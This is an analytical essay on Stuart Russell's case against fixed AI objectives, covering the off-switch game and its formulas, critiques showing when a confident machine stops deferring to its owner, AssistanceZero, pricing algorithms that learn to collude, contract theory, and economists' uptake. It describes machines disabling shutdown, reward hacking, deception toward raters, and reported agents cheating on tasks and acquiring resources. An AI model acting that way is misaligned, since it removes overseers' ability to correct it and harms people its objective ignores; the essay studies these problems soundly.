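- defer to the owner: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is best because the owner can block the bad outcome and still allow the good one. The machine lets the owner switch it off because doing so serves the owner, without needing a separate rule that tells it to obey.

Now suppose the owner makes mistakes. With probability e she vetoes a good action or approves a bad one. Deferring is then worth

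0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. If e is one half, her decision is a coin toss that carries no information, and deferring is worth only 2.

A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to its owner. If it gives the +10 outcome a probability of 1, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), where e is the probability that the owner makes a mistake. Deferring to an infallible owner therefore makes no difference, and deferring to a fallible one lowers the expected value. This applies to every machine in the standard model, including one whose objective is wrong.

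Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the human always decides rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also derive a formula for a fallible human, assuming that the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the machine)

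Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is, on average, to approve an action as its true value rises. The second term is the machine's expected loss if it were overruled at random, as when lightning cuts the power.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine makes worse choices when it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. Making machines as uncertain as possible, as the formula might suggest, therefore has a drawback.

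Russell cites two other results in *Daedalus*. The first is that a machine solving an assistance game has a value to humans of at least zero, given certain assumptions about which preferences it initially treats as possible and how biased its starting probabilities are. This guarantee is modest, and it is an average over those starting probabilities. The second is that such a machine will generally leave alone any feature of the world if it has no information about that feature's value to people. Even with no information about people's preferences, it will take actions that widen their options. The argument for leaving things alone assumes that people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves.

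### When the machine has learned enough to stop asking

The off-switch result gets weaker as the machine learns. If p is the machine's probability that the action in the example is good, deferring beats acting only if the owner's error rate is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Probability that the action is good | Error rate above which the machine stops deferring |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
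| 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Few people have an error rate as low as 0.2 per cent on any subject. Supporters of Russell's view can reply that a well-informed machine should sometimes overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. If the machine's probabilities are sound, it stops deferring only when deferring would do more harm than good.

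But the reply depends on those probabilities. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking. That is harmless for a hotel booking, but Neth then supposes that Rob is just as confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

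The main reason for making machines uncertain about their objective was that nobody can write down the correct one. Neth points out that it is presumably just as hard to write down the correct starting probabilities over objectives, and once people can send misleading signals, those probabilities determine whether the machine defers. The difficulty has therefore moved from specifying the objective to specifying the probabilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives related examples in which a programmer's error in describing the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on something smaller, such as one verified module.

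Neth also doubts that AI systems would always value learning. The proof assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly, but exact revision is computationally intractable. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it.

These objections defeat the guarantee implied by Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" machines, but they are less serious for the design itself. In the hotel example, with a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, asking is worth 39.68 and booking at once is worth 40, so a penalty of half a point for acting without permission would make Rob ask. However, somebody would have to choose the penalty by hand, and a very confident machine considering a very large action would need a much bigger one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)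 supports a more modest version of Russell's claim: when people are only partly rational, uncertainty is necessary for a machine to leave its off switch alone, though it may not be sufficient.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the action is worth. If there were other sources, a machine might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide on its own.

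### Whose preferences, and at what time

A machine also has to infer preferences from people who do not always act on them. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. He says a machine must account for how people actually think, including the way they break large tasks into smaller ones.

*Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* describes a proof that machines cannot learn human preferences from observation alone. If an agent may be irrational, its behaviour doesn't reveal its goals without further assumptions, because the same chess move can come from a good player trying to win or a hopeless one trying to lose. Russell replied that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov, who won a game against Deep Blue in 1997, was trying to lose and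 won by mistake. He is right about Kasparov, but people find the idea ridiculous because of what they already know about chess players. A machine would need that background knowledge too, and a model trained on human writing may be a good source of it.

Preferences also change, a problem Russell leaves open. He asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035 or some average of the two. He also worries that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He told CNN in 2023 that social media algorithms had already learned to make people more predictable. An off switch is little help here, since people whose preferences have changed may see no reason to press it. A machine told to serve only the preferences people started with would work against anyone who had sincerely changed their mind.

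Russell also doesn't claim to have solved the problem of many people with conflicting interests. The difficulties he lists include the preferences of evil people, the desire to outrank others, and the problem of comparing one person's gain with another's loss. These are old questions in economics and moral philosophy, and they would also arise for a machine with a fixed objective. But conflicting interests weaken the off-switch result. A factory owner would approve some actions that her neighbours would veto, so her approval shows only that an action is good for her.

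Russell is least hopeful about enforcement. Someone malicious could remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system, and the world has a poor record of stopping malicious software. According to InternetUA, he now wants governments to require certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for airliners, though this would restrain companies more than criminals. He also fears that law-abiding people will ask for machines that help them slightly too much, and will slowly lose the ability to run their own civilisation.

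### Whether anyone can build it

The machine in the off-switch example makes only one decision, but real assistance takes thousands. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best joint strategy for the human and the machine is intractable in general. Until recently, researchers had solved only toy versions of the problem with fewer than twenty possible goals.

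*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a project Russell worked on, went much further. In a game built in the block-building video game Minecraft, an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because its guesses early in training were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, it helped slightly more, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses those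 estimates to plan.

With a simulated person, AssistanceZero cut the number of building actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others.

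This is good evidence that assistance games are not hopelessly hard to compute. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could keep control of such an assistant. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's starting probabilities were about right. Neth doubts anyone can meet that condition in the real world. The assistant also had no off switch, so the test could not show whether it would disable one.

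### Whether the standard model describes today's language models

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. Russell described the second step to CNN as saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" He said in the same interview that all AI technology so far depends on putting in a fixed objective. This is a fair description of training, since the first stage minimises prediction error and the second usually maximises a score from another model trained on human ratings.

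But a trained system may not pursue the objective that its developers used to train it. In *Daedalus* Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones that people had inserted. A year later he told CNN that a model trained to imitate people, who have purposes, would naturally end up with similar goals, and that nobody knows whether today's models have goals of their own. Unlike Midas, who knew what he had wished for, the developers of a language model may be unable to find out what it is pursuing. Making a system uncertain about its objective helps when people state the objective badly, but not when training produces a different goal altogether.

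Language models also partly resemble Russell's alternative, because nobody writes their objective by hand and users tell them what they want during the conversation. Russell says the main difference between the two approaches is whether machines receive information about people's preferences while running. But Laidlaw and colleagues see two faults in the way language models are usually trained. Raters can be fooled, which rewards deception, and rating one answer at a time gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant.

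They propose training language models in an assistance game instead. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help over several messages, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score. They have not tested this, and the judge's verdict would also be a learned approximation of what people want, which a capable assistant might learn to exploit. Neth adds that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Even a model trained this way might not behave like the machine in the off-switch theorem.

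Events in 2026 have supported Russell's warning more clearly than his diagnosis. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), committed critics of AI development, describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* groups of AI agents that cooperated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Russell expects capable machines with wrong objectives to behave this way, but systems that picked up bad habits in training without any stable objective might do the same, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

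## How economists used the essay

Economists have made little direct use of the Oxford essay. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed one citation of it on a page updated in July 2025. In March 2025 the index listed four citations of the special issue's opening article and nine of *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), an article on pricing software from the same issue. These counts omit most citations by computer scientists and lawyers. No economist appears to have responded to the essay at length, either to accept or to reject its argument about objectives.

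The essay's place in the issue may be part of the reason, since a bank regulator in 2021 could reasonably have put off reading its twelve pages. Bholat had told the 2020 conference that its subject was what AI might do to the economy and what this would mean for institutions like the Bank of England. In their opening article, Bholat and Susskind begin with the growing use of AI in finance, then discuss consumers and competition, then central bankers and regulators, and end with "a more distant world" of far more advanced AI. Articles on pricing software likewise come before those on human and machine decisions, and Russell's essay comes after both.

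Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser (2021) cite Russell's essay in *Comparing minds and machines*, the article printed just before his. They compare how humans and AI make decisions, and ask which kind of intelligence is better for the stability of the financial system. They argue that well-designed partnerships between people and machines could reduce systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole system. According to Central Banking's *Haldane warns against blind trust in AIs*, they say that AI should neither be responsible for financial firms' risk management nor supervise firms on its own.

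Russell also wants people to stay in charge, but he thinks the case for human control gets stronger as machines improve, because a more capable machine does more damage with a wrong objective. If the case rests instead on dividing work according to the strengths of people and machines, it weakens as machines improve. Russell could still use the comparison of their strengths. In the off-switch example, deferring to a person is worthwhile only if she makes few enough mistakes, so somebody has to find out how many mistakes people make.

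### Pricing software that learns to collude

The article on pricing software describes the issue's nearest thing to a working example of Russell's problem. The main experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms compete, and each leaves its prices to a program whose objective is the firm's long-run profit. The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates, called Q, of the long-run profit from charging a given price after a given pair of prices in the previous period. After each period it updates one entry:

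new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + γ × best Q available next period)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 50. If the price earns a profit of 4 and the best estimate for the next period is 60, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (4 + 57) = 51.1. The program usually charges the price with the highest Q, but sometimes tries a price at random to see what happens.

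The researchers ran 1,000 sessions. The programs could not communicate, and they had no instructions to collude and no description of the market. They still captured about 80 per cent of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a single monopolist. For example, if the firms would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a perfect cartel, the programs would earn them about 140.

High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut prices too, a price war followed, and both gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable. Assad and colleagues add that prices fell to the competitive level when γ was zero, as expected if the threat of future punishment was keeping them up. With three or four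 firms there was less collusion, but still a lot.

The experiment's main weakness is that the programs' behavior took hundreds of thousands of periods to stabilize. At one price change a day, that would take centuries, although the programs began raising prices much earlier.

Evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. Stations do not announce what pricing software they use, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within eight weeks. Because better-run stations might adopt the software and also earn more for other reasons, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which reflects head-office decisions more than any one manager's quality.

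Adopting the software raised the average margin by 0.7 cents a litre, or about 9 per cent. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose by about 28 per cent if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the software gradually learned to collude. If it had simply been bad at competing, margins should have risen at once.

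Assad and colleagues estimate that universal adoption of pricing programs could cost German drivers nearly €500 million a year. This is probably too high, because they assume that every car uses 40 litres a week. At seven litres per 100 kilometres, that is enough to drive almost 30,000 kilometres a year. They also have to infer which stations adopted the programs, and they cannot tell whether neighbouring stations bought the same one, in which case the supplier might be coordinating their prices. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), a 2024 version of the study found higher margins in markets with two or three stations, and several other studies support the idea that pricing programs can learn to collude. It was still unclear how their collusion compares with people's.

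The experiment supports one part of Russell's argument. People gave a learning program a fixed objective, and it achieved that objective by colluding, which nobody had told it to do, at the expense of customers whom the objective left out. But the firms got what they asked for, and a petrol company with higher margins may be pleased with the result, unlike Midas. A program that deferred to its owner would keep colluding if the owner liked the profits, so the case illustrates the conflict of interests that Russell leaves open better than it does loss of control. The programs also did not resist correction, since the researchers could override them at any time. The case would be closer to the Midas story if the owner would never knowingly have joined a cartel.

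Assad and colleagues discuss remedies that do not require a machine to be uncertain about its objective. In many countries collusion without communication is legal, because the authorities look for evidence of an agreement. They cannot observe what a manager is thinking, but they could test a program by forcing a price cut, as the researchers did. Online marketplaces could also give more prominence to sellers who lower their prices, which would change the prices that achieve each program's objective without changing the objective itself.

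### Contracts that leave things out

Economists have studied badly stated objectives for decades in contract theory. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that theory to AI. The paper predates Russell's essay by three years, and both its authors belonged to his centre at Berkeley, so it is neither a response to the essay nor independent support for it.

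A complete contract would state a worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. People cannot write one because they fail to foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Sometimes they prefer to leave gaps and settle the details once they know more. AI designers fail to specify rewards completely for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. Drawing on economics, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, which is also one of Russell's premises.

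Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine can conflict with its designer even though, unlike a worker, it has no interests of its own and only the objective the designer gives it. They say the conflict appears as soon as that objective differs from what the designer really wants, because a machine pursuing it can then work against the designer's wishes.

Contract theory also suggests a remedy that Russell does not offer, which is to weaken the rewards for whatever is easiest to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative work that is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less strongly than they could, because they cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. This approach keeps a fixed objective, whereas Russell would make the machine unsure of what people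 want.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed that employees have less reason to investigate a problem if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule them, so a boss can sometimes get better work by staying uninformed. Similarly, giving people enough information to use an off switch well might reduce a machine's incentive to learn. The simple off-switch example avoids this problem by assuming that the owner already knows what the action is worth.

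Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to ask for human input might show how well its objective matches ours, since a badly aligned machine loses more when people overrule it. They acknowledge that a badly aligned machine could pass a simple version of this test by asking only about harmless matters.

Their main proposal concerns what a contract leaves out. Suppose a contract pays a mover for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. She walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, nobody would care about a broken vase, unless the vase was sacred and the patients believed that breaking it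 would anger the gods. The robot would have to predict what the community would condemn in each case and count that as a penalty.

This supports Russell's diagnosis but challenges his remedy. Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want them to learn a group's norms as well, which they say cannot be reduced to individual preferences. Russell could answer that he already treats institutions as evidence of what people want. But the difference matters for a pricing program, whose owner may want high prices that a shared norm against price-fixing would discourage. Where silent collusion is legal, the norm would have to be stricter than the law to rule it out.

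### The income figure at Google DeepMind

Russell's income figure reappeared in a paper by AI researchers, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close to Russell's general-purpose AI. It cites the *Daedalus* essay for a tenfold rise in world output, worth $13,500 trillion, the same amount as Russell's $13.5 quadrillion.

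The figure does not quite fit Shah and colleagues' use of it. They focus on AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, whereas Russell's tenfold rise also requires robots that can build bridges and run mines. They also call the 5 per cent a discount factor, but it is a discount rate. With a discount factor of 0.05, a dollar next year would be worth five cents today, and Russell's extra income would be worth only about $35 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the total they quote, which is correctly calculated using 5 per cent as a rate.

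Russell uses the number to explain why companies and governments will not stop investing, whereas Shah and colleagues use it as part of their case that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks, provided that developers take proper precautions. They add other economic estimates, including one that world output in 2100 would be 56 per cent higher if every child acquired basic skills. That estimate is evidence for the value of schooling, but the gain would be a benefit of AI only if AI helped deliver the schooling.

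DeepMind adopted Russell's figure but not his alternative to the standard model. Shah and colleagues concentrate on safety methods that fit into current ways of building AI, though a few of these resemble his proposal. They suggest training systems to check with the user before important, irreversible actions, and using a system's uncertainty to decide when its work needs closer inspection. One of Shah's co-authors, Anca Dragan, also co-wrote the off-switch paper with Russell.

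### What central banks now discuss

Economists who work with central banks have since given advanced AI more attention. In *Intelligent financial system*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) think it prudent to take a wide range of scenarios seriously, including AGI. They cite Russell and Norvig's textbook, but only to define AI as computer systems that do tasks typically requiring human intelligence. This definition leaves out objectives, the part of the standard model that economics shares and Russell considers dangerous.

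On 23 and 24 June 2026 the Bank of England held a conference on AI powerful enough to transform the economy. The programme, *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers productivity, jobs, monetary policy and long-run interest rates. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, gave the keynote (Korinek, 2026, *Transformative AI*). He argued that land once limited growth, that labour became the limit in the industrial age, and that advanced AI would remove that limit too.

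Korinek also considered the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Heavy investment in AI would push it up, while worried workers who saved more would push it down. In an economy run by machines, he expects it to settle at

r* = A − δ

where A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines and δ is the share of the machines that wears out. If $100 of machines produced $30 a year and lost $10 in value, the rate would be 20 per cent. This matters for Russell's total, because he discounts future income at 5 per cent. At 20 per cent, the same extra income would be worth about $3.4 quadrillion, a quarter of his figure. The boom that produced the income could therefore make its present value much smaller.

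There is no sign that Russell's essay led to the conference, and Korinek came to these questions through the economics of growth. He covers the control of AI only briefly in his slides. He mentions taxes aimed at safety risks, and lists "AI alignment and oversight" among the work that might remain for people, alongside sport, the arts and religion. He expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper "in aligned scenarios", which assumes that someone has solved the control problem Russell describes. None of the talks on the two-day programme has that problem in its title.
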